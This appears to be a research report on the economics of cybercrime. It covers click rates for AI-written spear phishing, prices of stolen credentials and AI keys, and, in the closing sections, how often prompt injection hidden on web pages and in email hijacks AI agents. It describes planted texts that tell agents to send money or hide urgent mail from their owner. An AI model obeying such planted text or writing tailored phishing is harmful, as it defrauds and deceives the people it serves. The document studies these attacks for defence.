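The gap in the last column is much wider than the gap in passwords because Google also checks whether a login comes from a familiar place and device. Phishing kits often collect the information needed to pass those checks. Thomas and colleagues found that 83% of kits recorded the victim's location and 18% asked for a phone number.

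Attackers still have to turn a hijacked account into money. Thomas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers deliberately leaked the passwords to 100 e-mail accounts, and most of the intruders searched the old messages for financial information. A mass attack therefore often ends with someone reading victims' mail one account at a time.

### Tailored messages from people and from language models

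Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether a language model could do the research and writing that make spear phishing (phishing aimed at a chosen person) expensive. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and randomly assigned each to one of four groups.

The first group received an ordinary phishing e-mail. The second received one written by human experts that offered everyone the same research position. The third received individual messages from an AI tool, which first searched the web for each person and wrote a profile. The fourth received messages from the same tool after a person had checked them and corrected any mistakes. The tool found accurate and useful information on 88% of its targets and confused 4% with somebody else.

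The ordinary e-mail got 12% of its recipients to click, compared with 54% for the experts, 54% for the AI alone and 56% for the AI with human help. Each group had about 25 people, so these percentages represent 3, 13, 14 and 14 people. The AI's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three-quarters, so the trial can't show whether the AI was slightly better or worse than the experts. It does show that both did much better than the ordinary e-mail.

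The tailored messages did about 4.5 times as well as the ordinary one, the same advantage that Herley took from a much older experiment. The larger change is in cost. Doing the AI's work by hand for four people took the researchers 34 minutes per person, while the AI did it for about four cents.

A criminal writing to strangers should expect fewer clicks, because the participants had volunteered for a study, had told the researchers their university and field, and expected targeted marketing e-mails. To make sure their messages arrived, the researchers toned down the ordinary e-mail until every mail program they tested accepted it, and sent all the messages in small batches to avoid spam filters. The 54% is therefore close to a rate per message delivered, whereas Storm's rates count every address on the list. However, the 54% may understate how often people clicked once they had opened the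 message. Only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity after signing up, so some of those who didn't click may never have opened it.

Better filters could reduce the number of tailored messages that arrive. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge e-mails, and it flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing messages and none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen legitimate e-mails are too few to show that a mail provider could use such a filter, because losing even 1% of genuine messages would annoy its customers.

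Few researchers can repeat the trial with real targets, because it involves deceiving people. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) instead compared participants' ratings of how suspicious different e-mails seemed. One group saw three e-mails written by a language model, another saw three real spear-phishing e-mails from an industry database, and both saw two harmless e-mails. Such ratings can test whether a message looks convincing, but they can't replace a click rate in a profit calculation, and people who know they are judging e-mails may be more careful than people going through their inbox.

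### How much is a click worth?

In the trial, a click led to a survey. Whether a real victim would have gone on to type in a password, and whether a criminal could have made money from it, were outside the experiment. Heiding and colleagues estimated the income from each message as

income per message = p × q × m

where p is the chance of a click, q is the chance that a click brings in money, and m is the amount. Only p came from the trial. For m they used an industry estimate of $136. They found no credible figure for q, so they borrowed the rates at which visitors to legitimate commercial websites become customers. The median is 2.35%, and the rates range from 0.6% in the weakest industry to 7.9% in the strongest.

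At the median rate, an AI-written message earns about $1.70 and costs about five cents, plus a minute of work. On those assumptions, a criminal who would otherwise earn the average Russian wage makes a profit of about $95 an hour. Ordinary phishing loses money under every assumption the researchers tried.

Mass phishing does so badly partly because the model counts 15 minutes of work for every ordinary phishing e-mail, as if each were written from scratch. In practice, a mass phisher sends one text to millions of people. The model also counts half an hour for each expert-written e-mail, although the experts in the trial wrote one message for their whole group. If 25 people receive the same message, that half hour brings in about $43 at the median rate instead of $1.70. The model leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which the researchers acknowledge makes its profit estimates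 too high.

AI-written phishing messages cost so little that they could still be profitable if people clicked much less often than in the trial. If strangers clicked a tenth as often as the volunteers, a message would earn about 17 cents at the median rate and about four cents at the lowest rate, slightly less than it costs.

Measured rates for q vary widely. In the Storm study, 0.27% of visitors to the pharmacy tried to buy something. In the study by Oest and colleagues, 7.42% of identified customers later suffered fraud, which is close to the top of the assumed range. Neither rate comes from people who clicked on a tailored message. A criminal who knows more about the victim might succeed more often, but tailored messages might also draw in more cautious people, who are harder to defraud. The researchers listed what happens after the click as a question for future work.

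### Why loss totals mislead

Many loss statistics are too unreliable to fill this gap, and Florêncio and Herley explain why in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). A typical survey asks a sample of people how much they lost, takes the average and multiplies it by the whole population. If one of 1,000 respondents claims a loss of $50,000, the average rises by $50, which adds $10 billion to the national total for a population of 200 million adults.

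A 2006 identity theft survey of about 5,000 people for the Federal Trade Commission excluded two answers that would have added $37.3 billion to its estimate of losses, tripling it. One answer didn't describe identity theft, and the other didn't match the record.

Errors in reported losses don't cancel out either, because people can exaggerate a loss without limit but can't report one below zero. The paper's title refers to surveys in which men report between three and nine times as many female partners as women report male ones. That is impossible on average, and most of the gap comes from a few men who claim very large numbers. Victims may also be more willing than others to answer a survey about crime. If half of them respond but only a tenth of everyone else does, victims will be about five times as common among respondents as in the population.

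Real losses are concentrated as well. In an older set of complaints to the FBI, the average loss was $5,580 but the median was only $575. Florêncio and Herley calculate that if losses follow the kind of curve economists use for wealth, a gap that large means 1% of victims bear 78% of the losses. The average loss is therefore a poor guide to what a typical victim is worth to a criminal.

The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online crime in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the losses reported to the FBI. The federation's figures for cryptocurrency and AI-enabled fraud are also about seven times the reported ones, so it appears to have assumed that every kind of victim is equally likely to report. But someone who has lost $100,000 is probably more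 likely to contact the FBI than someone who has lost $50.

### What the FBI counted in 2025

The FBI's figures don't have the multiplication problem because they are totals of the complaints people file with its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints. Reported losses were $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. The table below gives the report's figures by age, and the last column shows the average loss per complaint, calculated from them.

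| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67.1 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563.1 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $2.957 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

People aged 60 and over make up roughly a quarter of Americans and filed roughly a quarter of the complaints that gave an age, so they don't seem to fall victim, or at least complain, much more often than others. They lose far more on average each time, presumably because they have more savings, but a few very large losses could account for much of the difference. About a fifth of all complaints, with some $4 billion in losses, are not included in the age groups.

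Reports of the same data also disagree. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts the rise in older people's losses since 2024 at 37%, while AARP, an association for older Americans, puts it at about 60%. The 37% may instead be the rise in the number of complaints from older people.

Phishing and spoofing (posing as a trusted sender) drew the most complaints of any type of crime, 191,561, but they aren't among the FBI's ten costliest crimes. The tenth, credit card and cheque fraud, cost $282 million, so losses from phishing and spoofing must have been lower than that, or less than $1,500 per complaint. Investment fraud cost $8.6 billion. Security Point Break (2026) gives the number of complaints as 72,984, which makes the average loss nearly $120,000. Business e-mail compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a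 payment, came next at $3 billion, followed by fake technical support at $2.1 billion.

The costliest crimes resemble tailored attacks because the criminal usually persuades a victim to hand over the money, often over a long conversation. Mass phishing produces many more complaints but much smaller losses. The FBI's categories exaggerate this contrast because a phishing e-mail can be the first step in a crime counted under another category.

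Complaints of phishing have fallen by about a third since 2023, when Heiding and colleagues put them at around 300,000. This doesn't necessarily mean that criminals send fewer messages, because people may have stopped reporting attempts that cost them nothing, or may be reporting the same events as other crimes.

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 181,565 complaints involved cryptocurrency, with losses of more than $11 billion. That is over half of all the money lost, which fits the earlier point that nobody can reverse a transfer of coins. The FBI also counted AI-related complaints for the first time and found 22,364, with losses of almost $893 million, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). The count probably misses many cases, because victims can report the use of AI only if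 they notice it, and a well-written e-mail gives them little reason to suspect it. It also doesn't show that AI caused the losses, since some of these victims might have fallen for a message written by a person.

### Mass and tailored attacks compared

The table shows both measured and assumed figures. The yields have different starting points, so dividing one row by another would be misleading. Storm's yields are per address on the mailing list, the financial company's are per person who had already reached a phishing page, and those in the two tailored rows are per person in a trial set up so that its e-mails would get through.

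| Attack | Cost per attempt | Yield | Return per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass: pharmacy spam, 2008 (Kanich and colleagues) | About $0.00008 through a hired service; less for a botnet's owner | One attempted purchase per 12.4 million addresses | About $98, of which a hired spammer might keep half |
| Mass: malware spam, 2008 (Kanich and colleagues) | Same | One person ran the file per 265,000 addresses (Postcard) or 178,000 (April Fool) | One more infected computer; cash value not measured |
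| Mass: phishing at one financial company, 2018–19 (Oest and colleagues) | Not measured | 7.42% of identified visitors later suffered fraud | Not published |
| Tailored: human experts, 2024 (Heiding and colleagues) | About $17 of labour at the average American wage, or 70 cents if 25 people get the same message | 54% clicked; 0.3% to 4.3% would lose money, on assumed rates | $136 (assumed) |
| Tailored: language model, 2024 (Heiding and colleagues) | About 5 cents, plus up to a minute of labour | 54% clicked; 0.3% to 4.3% would lose money, on assumed rates | $136 (assumed) |

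## What are stolen accounts and agent credentials worth?

Many thieves who break into someone's accounts sell the access instead of emptying the accounts themselves. Their prices give a rough idea of what different victims are worth, which the studies of spam and phishing couldn't measure. Most of the figures come from security companies that watch criminal forums and record asking prices. Buyers may pay less or not buy at all.

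### From a bulk file to a working login

The cheapest stolen data is sold in bulk. According to Securelist's *Following the digital trail*, published by the security company Kaspersky, an archive of millions of records can cost as little as $50. The buyers are often middlemen, who sort the records, run programs to test which passwords still work, and combine what they have on each person. They then sell the working accounts for more.

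Each infostealer log holds what the malware copied from one computer. SOCRadar's *Dark Web Price Index 2026* (2026) puts the price of a single log at $5 to $50. eSentire's *Hackers are celebrating holidays big this year* describes four logs containing ChatGPT or OpenAI logins that cost $10 each on a site called Russian Market. Buyers there can filter logs by country and by the websites whose passwords they contain, so they can choose a victim without doing any research. SOCRadar reports that a log less than 48 hours old can cost several times as much as an older one, because its passwords and login cookies still work.

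Access to a company's network costs the most. Brokers buy cheap logs, check whether any of the passwords open an employer's systems, and sell the ones that do, often to ransomware gangs. According to SOCRadar, access found in a $10 log can be listed for tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### What buyers chose in one market

A stolen password alone often fails because services like Google also check the device. *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (Campobasso and Allodi, 2020) describes an invite-only Russian market that sells a way around these checks. Each "profile" contains one victim's passwords, cookies and technical details of their browser. The market also supplies an extension that makes the buyer's browser look like the victim's. The researchers did not name the market or buy anything from it.

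They collected the prices of about 262,000 profiles. Half cost $5 or less, and the most expensive 5% cost more than $20. For a random sample, they recorded which websites each victim had accounts with and estimated how much each feature added to the price, with the others held constant. A crypto account added about $10, a bank or payment account $6, and an online shop account $3. A tenfold rise in the GDP per person of the victim's country added only about $1.

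That last figure leaves out part of the effect of national wealth, because people in rich countries also have more bank and shop accounts. Without adjusting for account type, the results imply a difference of about $5 for a tenfold rise in GDP.

Sellers set these prices, so they show only what sellers thought buyers wanted. *Know Your Cybercriminal* (Campobasso and Allodi, 2023) examined what people bought. Between January and June 2021, a program sampled each day's new profiles, and the researchers counted a profile as sold if it disappeared and didn't return. The average profile cost $21.32, and the most expensive 5% cost $59 or more. The profiles that sold cost more than average, at a mean of $25.96, so buyers weren't simply looking for bargains.

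Buyers strongly preferred North American profiles, which made up 12% of the profiles on offer but 35% of sales. European profiles made up 62% of the offer and 44% of sales, so a North American profile was about four times as likely to sell as a European one. For several weeks in the spring, buyers took almost every North American profile that appeared. When those were scarce, they bought more of the available European profiles, but they still didn't buy indiscriminately. When supply from all regions shrank in April, the share of profiles that sold fell too.

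Campobasso and Allodi also tried to work out which features swayed buyers, but their model explains only 28% of the variation in what sold. Of that explained variation, about 40% comes from the browser and its cookies, 17% from the operating system, 9% from the wealth of the country, 6% from the mix of accounts and 3% from the price. Buyers may have preferred Chrome simply because the market's extension ran on it, and they seem to have avoided old versions of Windows.

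It is surprising that the mix of accounts matters so little. The researchers suggest that a victim's wealth is the same however many ways there are to reach it, so a buyer needs only a few accounts that work. Another possible explanation is that the extra sellers charged for crypto and bank accounts cancelled out much of the advantage of choosing them. Sellers charged little extra for accounts from rich countries, so buyers could still gain by picking Americans. If agent thieves have similar preferences, Muse's American owners are attractive targets.

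Campobasso and Allodi estimate that the market advertised about 97,655 profiles in 161 days and sold between 20,000 and 28,000 of them, leaving 71% to 80% unsold. They describe these as first-day sales, but only about 10% of the profiles in their sample sold within a day, so the totals appear to include later sales. The chance of a sale was negligible after six days.

The market took in between $540,000 and $715,000 over the period, or $5.50 to $7.30 for each person whose data it advertised. That range is a better guide to an ordinary victim's value than the average price of $21, because it includes people whose data didn't sell. Malware had already infected the computers of everyone advertised, but no customer would pay the asking price for most people's data. The unsold data may still have reached criminals in other ways, and the market's operators kept a copy.

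### Prices in 2025 and 2026

The table gives more recent prices for the kinds of account that a personal agent might hold.

| For sale | Asking price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bank login | $350 on average, from $70 to $2,000 | Securelist, 2025 |
| Bank login | $200–500 with a low balance, $1,000 or more with a high one | SOCRadar, 2026 |
| Crypto account | $105 on average, from $60 to $400 | Securelist, 2025 |
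| Crypto exchange account | About $100 to more than $1,000 | SOCRadar, 2026 |
| Online shop account | $20 on average | Securelist, 2025 |
| Social media account | $3 on average | Securelist, 2025 |
| Social media account | $20–50 | SOCRadar, 2026 |
| Messaging account | $2.50 on average | Securelist, 2025 |
| Account at a large internet portal | $0.90 on average | Securelist, 2025 |

The two companies report fairly similar prices for bank and crypto accounts, but their prices for social media accounts differ by a factor of about ten. They may have looked at different products, since old accounts with many followers cost more than new ones. Techlicious gives similar prices for logins to two crypto exchanges, $107.50 for Coinbase and $160 for Binance.

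Neither company gives a price for e-mail accounts. The closest category is probably internet portals, the cheapest in Securelist's table. That price seems low for something that can give access to the owner's other accounts, but e-mail passwords are plentiful, and a buyer has to read the mail to find out whether an inbox leads to anything valuable.

### Reselling paid AI access

Stolen AI access has had its own market only since about 2024. Morin's *LLMjacking* (2026) dates the first documented thefts to May 2024 and the first marketplace with clear evidence of resale to early 2026. That marketplace offered access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below the official price, according to Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*.

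A thief usually makes money from a stolen key by adding it to a resale service. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls these services transfer stations. Customers send their questions to the station, which passes them to the AI provider using one of a large pool of keys, many of them stolen. Unit 42 has seen stations use stolen credentials within minutes of their exposure, and has seen nearly a million dollars in charges build up before a victim stopped the misuse.

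Demand comes partly from people who can't buy access officially. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes researchers in China, where providers restrict access, and students who can't afford prices set for companies. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that developers in China can buy access to Anthropic's Claude for as little as 10% of the normal price. Criminals also buy accounts. According to a staff member at eSentire, criminals expect AI companies to close any account used for phishing, so they prefer cheap ones they can throw away.

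*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports sellers offering discounts of 70% to 90%. One seller in eSentire's report charged $6.99 for a month of shared access to ChatGPT Plus, which normally costs $20. Another charged $120 to upgrade a customer's own account to ChatGPT Pro for a month, against the official $200. eSentire thinks such sellers probably pay with stolen cards, which cost $5 to $20 each. If so, selling AI subscriptions is also a way to turn stolen cards into cash without having to deliver goods.

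Stolen keys compete with access that costs the seller almost nothing. Kirk describes Poison Claude, a service with nearly 900 active users that ran on free credits Amazon gives to new customers. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* presents it as a market for stolen logins, but Kirk's account suggests that it mainly abused promotional offers. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted 513 free programs that turn the free versions of AI products into a service other software can use, and 93% of them dated from 2026. Growth in this kind of access lowers the price a thief can charge for an ordinary account.

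A stolen key with no spending limit can be worth far more than the usual price of a bank login. Kirk mentions a software architect who received a bill for $25,000 of AI use that he hadn't authorised. If the thief resold all of it at 70% to 90% off, it would have brought in an estimated $2,500 to $7,500. With a $50 limit on the key, the same calculation gives $5 to $15. eSentire also expects private customers to notice the charges sooner than businesses do.

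Few infostealer victims have such a key. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* reports finding 24 AI keys that still worked in logs from 5,871 infected computers, which a seller had released as a free sample in August 2026. At most one computer in 245 therefore had a working key. OpenClaw owners are much more likely to have one, and Okta notes that pasting it into the configuration file as plain text is a quick way to get started. Some newer infostealers already search for the configuration files of AI tools.

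### Entry to a company's network

Estimates of the price of access to company systems are hard to reconcile. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) gives an average asking price of $113,275 in the second half of 2025, up from $2,726 a year earlier. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, cites figures from the firm Darkweb IQ in which the average fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to an oversupply of cheap access that is of limited use to buyers.

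Most of the price rise Rapid7 reported probably comes from two forums it added in 2025. Prices on one, DarkForums, were far higher than anywhere else, and the average on the other, RAMP, was almost $6,400. In late 2024, before it added them, Rapid7 found that nearly 40% of offers cost between $500 and $1,000.

Payment data also support the lower figures. The Record reports that Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, saw about $14 million go to these brokers, roughly the same as in earlier years. At Rapid7's average price of $113,275, that would pay for only about 124 sales. The true total is higher because Chainalysis can count only payments to brokers it has identified, but most buyers evidently pay much less than that average.

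An agent's owner may be worth more to these brokers than to a bank thief, but only if the agent has access to company systems. In Rapid7's data, three-quarters of the offers that stated a privilege level were for accounts that work across a company's whole network, and none were for an ordinary account on a single machine. A broker might want a developer's agent that holds keys to company systems, but probably not an agent that reads a shopkeeper's e-mail. However, Securelist notes that criminals look for accountants and senior executives when they sort stolen data.

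### Why a login costs so much less than the balance

A bank login sells for a small fraction of the money in the account. McAfee Labs research from about 2015 found that a login for an account holding $2,200 cost $190, or 8.6% of the balance, according to Information Security Buzz's *Hidden Data Economy report exposes price points for stolen data*. A login for an account holding $20,000 cost $1,200, or 6%, even though the price included a way to move the money secretly. In 2026 SOCRadar found that accounts with six-figure balances sold for several thousand dollars, a few per cent of the balance.

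The most that a sensible buyer would pay is

highest price = s × k × B − c

where B is the balance, s is the chance that the money leaves the account and the bank doesn't get it back, k is the share left after paying the people who launder it, and c is the cost of the buyer's own work. Suppose s is 20%, k is a half and the work costs $30. Then the buyer of a $2,200 account could expect to keep $220 and would pay at most $190. These numbers are invented to match McAfee's price, and other combinations would match it too. They show how a few ordinary obstacles can make $2,200 worth only $190.

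The chance s is low because banks can block or reverse transfers. The share k is low because the buyer needs money mules, whom Herley identified as the limit on the whole business. A criminal whose mules can handle five transfers a week cannot use a sixth login that week.

Stolen logins are plentiful. Kaspersky found that criminals were freely sharing the credentials of more than a million online bank accounts in 2025, according to Business Cafe's *Kaspersky report*. With so many sellers and so few money mules, sellers have to cut their prices, and whoever controls the mules keeps most of the profit.

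SOCRadar lists money laundering at about 2% of the sum, which seems low if laundering is the hard part. The company doesn't explain what the fee covers, but it may cover only disguising money that a criminal already controls, which is easier than getting it out of a victim's bank before anyone notices.

Prices probably understate the value of the best accounts as well. A thief who can see $50,000 in an account and has a way to take it has no reason to sell the login for $1,000. The logins for sale are more likely to be ones the thief couldn't use or hadn't checked. SOCRadar describes crypto logins as a direct route to funds that need no laundering, yet they cost less on average than bank logins. This may be because thieves empty the full wallets themselves and sell the rest.

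### What changes when an agent can pay

An agent that can spend its owner's money removes some of these obstacles. A hijacker doesn't need the copied browser details that the Russian market sells. The agent's payments may also pass for the owner's, which would raise s, unless the agent's provider or the bank asks the owner to approve them. The agent does the work, which brings c close to zero.

Thieves still need mules for bank transfers, because the money has to arrive in somebody's account. Cryptocurrency payments don't need a mule, and Campus Technology's *Attackers Change Tactics as Ransomware Payoffs Decline* (2025) lists the difficulty of reversing them as one reason ransomware gangs ask for cryptocurrency. Investigators can still trace the coins, so a thief may want to pay someone to disguise them.

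Suppose, in the formula, that hijacking the agent doubles s to 40% and reduces c to $1. With $2,200 in a bank account and k still at a half, access to the agent would be worth about $440. With the same sum in coins and a laundering fee of 2%, it would be worth about $860. Both figures are estimates based on invented rates. With these rates, the agent more than doubles the value of the bank account, and switching from bank money to coins nearly doubles it again.

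### What one agent's credentials would fetch

None of these price lists has a category for hijacked agents, so the next table estimates the value of one by adding up the average prices for its accounts. This assumes a thief copies the credentials and sells each one separately.

| Stored credential | Estimated price |
|---|---|
| E-mail account, using the price for internet portals | $0.90 |
| Messaging account | $2.50 |
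| Social media account | $3.00 |
| Online shop account | $20.00 |
| AI key with a $50 spending limit | $10.00 |
| *Total for an agent without a bank or crypto account* | *$36.40* |
| Bank login | $350.00 |
| Crypto exchange account | $105.00 |
| *Total for an agent with everything* | *$491.40* |

The bank login makes up 71% of the total and is the least certain item. Many apps connect to a bank only to read the balance and payment history, and a thief couldn't sell that access for the price of a full login. Without the bank login, the total falls to about $140, mostly from the crypto account.

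If a quarter of hijacked agents had a full bank login and none had crypto, selling every credential would bring in an average of about $124 per agent, compared with the $50 per agent that the mass attacker in the earlier worked example spent. But most stolen goods don't sell. If buyers took only 20% to 29% of the credentials, as in the Russian market, the average would fall to between $25 and $36, and the attacker would lose money. On these rough figures, an attacker who can only sell credentials has little reason to target ordinary agent owners, but one who can empty the accounts might target them.

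Thieves who sell all of a victim's credentials together usually get less than they would by selling them separately. Under Campobasso and Allodi's 2020 pricing formula, a rich-country victim's crypto, bank, shop and social media accounts, with about 30 logins in all, would have cost roughly $28. An ordinary log costs $10. Buyers pay so little because nobody has checked whether the passwords work or whether the accounts hold any money. Each extra login also added less to the price than the one before.

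Access to an agent might escape that discount if the seller first has the agent report its connections and balances, so that buyers know what the bundle contains. The accounts can also make each other more valuable. Campobasso and Allodi quote a user of the Russian market who claimed to have bought goods through a victim's Amazon account and set up filters in the victim's e-mail to hide the notices. An inbox is worth 90 cents alone, but if it raised the chance of emptying a $2,200 bank account from 20% to 40%, it would add $220 to what a buyer should pay for the bank login. This is again an illustration, since nobody has measured how much an inbox improves the odds.

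A thief can sell this kind of access only if it can be transferred to a buyer. The files of an OpenClaw installation are easy to copy, like any other log of stolen data. Someone who hijacks Muse with hidden text may have no files to copy, and would have to make money by using the agent before the owner or Meta cuts off access.

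## How often does hidden text hijack an agent, and who plants it?

An attacker who can't copy an agent's credentials may still give the agent orders through prompt injection, by planting text for it to read. This works much like phishing, except that the attacker has to fool the agent instead of its owner. The attacker's income depends on how many agents read the planted text and how many of them obey it. Researchers have studied both, but mostly separately, by counting planted text on public web pages and testing obedience in the laboratory.

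### How much planted text is on the web?

The largest count comes from Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive. They looked for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. After reviewing the matches to remove tutorials and articles that only discuss the subject, they confirmed 12,075 cases on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two services that scan the internet for servers supplied more cases, for a total of 15,387.

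Few of these cases came from criminals. Website operators planted 78% of them on their own sites, and another 20% were in material that other people post on a platform, such as job adverts. Visitors' comments and similar contributions made up only 1.4%.

The operators mainly object to programs that copy their pages for AI companies. In 8,894 cases the planted text was meant to disrupt an AI system, usually by asking for nonsense such as a string of random numbers. In 4,093 cases it contained instructions not to reuse personal information or copyrighted text. In 3,096 it was meant to expose bots, for example by instructing any AI that filled in a form to include a certain word. In 1,521 it was meant to elicit praise for a product, a website or a job applicant. Some cases had more than one aim. Only 13 were attempts to extract data, and nine of those were aimed only at the AI system's own hidden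 instructions.

Most of the planted text is copied. Khodayari and colleagues sorted it into 363 templates and found that 54 of them covered 95% of the cases. Copied text takes little effort to plant, but it is also easier for a filter to recognise.

The count could be too low because a search for known phrases misses unusual wording and most languages other than English. The archive also leaves out pages behind a login, and it may miss planted text that a website shows only to visitors that look like AI agents. On the other hand, about half of the cases were in HTTP headers, which are technical notes that a server sends with a page. An agent that reads only the page's text would never see them.

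Google searched several editions of the same archive and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a rate that would triple them in a year if it continued. Google didn't publish the counts, so the rise may have started from a very small number. Its researchers mostly found individual website authors who were running experiments or playing pranks. They saw few attempts to steal data, and little sign that attackers were using the more advanced methods security researchers published in 2025.

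Google says this is because prompt injection used to be difficult and a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out the attacker's orders reliably. It expects more attacks because agents have become more capable, and therefore more valuable to hijack, and because attackers have begun to automate their work.

### How often would an agent come across it?

By a rough calculation, planted text on the open web posed little risk to an ordinary owner in late 2025. An agent that read 100 random web pages a day would meet planted text of any kind about once every three and a half years. Khodayari and colleagues found only ten pages with text meant to extract data, so the agent would meet one of those about once in 3,300 years. Ten million such agents would together meet about 3,000 a year. If agents obeyed 0.6% of the time, the rate that Khodayari and colleagues measured for commercial models, attackers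 would hijack about 18 agents a year.

Agents don't choose pages at random. They probably read popular sites more often, and the researchers found less planted text there. But an attacker can put text where agents are likely to look, such as in a product review or on a page written to rank well in searches.

E-mail is a better channel for an attacker, who can choose who receives the text, and an agent that manages an inbox will normally read it. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same e-mail to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows the hidden text when summarising the mail. Neither Google nor Khodayari and colleagues looked at e-mail, so their counts are weak evidence about the messages that reach a personal agent.

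### Attempts to take money

Unit 42 published twelve cases of planted text that it had found on live websites, and four of them were attempts to make an agent spend money. One page instructed agents to buy a pair of running shoes for $45, another to make a donation, and a third to sign the owner up for a paid subscription. The fourth case, on two related websites, instructed agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account.

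Unauthorised transactions made up 6.2% of the attempts that Unit 42 detected across the web. The most common aim was nonsense output, at 28.6%, followed by destroying data, at 14.2%. Deleting someone's files earns an attacker nothing without a ransom demand, so a lot of this activity looks more like vandalism than an attempt to make money.

Unit 42 saw the attempts but not their results. One seller of dubious "military glasses" had put 24 hidden messages on a single page to get it past an AI system that checks adverts. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working on a real ad checker. Even if a payment attempt worked, PayPal could reverse it. An owner would probably notice a missing $5,000, though a $45 purchase might pass as the owner's own.

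The security company Forcepoint found similar pages, including one with complete details for a PayPal payment and another that led to a donation link. Some may be the same sites that Unit 42 found. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint's researchers thought that templates shared across several websites pointed to organised tooling. Neither they nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Shared templates are weak evidence on their own, since Khodayari and colleagues found that ordinary website operators also copy each other's text.

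By August 2026, there was more direct evidence of criminal interest. Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents this way. Such tools would matter more than the number of planted pages because they would let people with little skill run the attack.

### How often do models obey?

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the text they had found worked. They took 100 of the planted messages and asked 13 language models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats. The models followed the planted text in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%.

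Small models were misled most often, 4.2% of the time overall and 8% when the researchers removed a page's code and left only the words. The code contains clues that a message is hidden, such as an instruction to display it in white on a white background, and without them the message looks like any other sentence. The two commercial models in the test followed the planted text in 5 of 800 trials, or 0.6%. In six trials, a model warned about the planted text but still obeyed it.

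These rates don't show how often an agent would hand over money. The models only had to write a summary, and a model may be more likely to follow an instruction to answer in German than one to make a payment. Most of the messages were also crude.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, studied attackers who were trying harder, in a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and gave the owner no hint of it in its answer. In one scenario, text in a marketing e-mail had to make an assistant mark an urgent message about a contract as read and leave it out of its summary.

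The contestants succeeded 8,648 times, in 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because contestants could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A criminal would have to find out or guess both.

Other results from the competition are more encouraging for attackers. Successes kept accumulating at about the same rate for each model, so the contestants didn't run out of methods that worked. Some methods worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. The prizes came to less than $5 per success. This understates the full cost because contestants also gave their time and may have competed for fun, but an attacker could reuse a good method on many agents.

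### The newest figures by model

Models have improved since then. Gray Swan turned the best attacks from its competitions into a standard test, and Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 includes results from it. The table shows how likely an attacker was to succeed at least once.

| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
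| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company | Not stated | 9.2% |
| Most other models | Not stated | 24% to 53% |

Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but Gray Swan ran the test, and the gap is large. The figures are less reliable as a forecast because the test uses a fixed list of attacks. When Anthropic launched Opus 5, the model's rate for 15 attempts was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The September figure of 4.8% is for the same model on a version of the test with 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios.

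A determined attacker can succeed far more often than a fixed list of attacks. Gray Swan also built an automated attacker, which it trained and tested on the same 40 coding tasks. An early version succeeded in 2.7% of its attempts against Opus 5, and a version trained for longer succeeded in 91%. Anthropic's additional safeguards, which inspect what an agent reads before the model acts on it, reduced that to 18%.

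Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real life, since real attackers don't know the details of their target and risk detection every time they try. That objection is fair for a company's private system but weaker for personal agents, because a criminal can sign up for the same product as the victims and practise on that account. The account wouldn't have any one owner's connections and habits, but it would have the same model and safeguards.

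In the test closest to a personal agent's work, Claude models used a web browser in 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Fable 5.1 followed the planted text in 2.6% of attempts without safeguards and in none with them. But OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem might never go away entirely, according to The Decoder.
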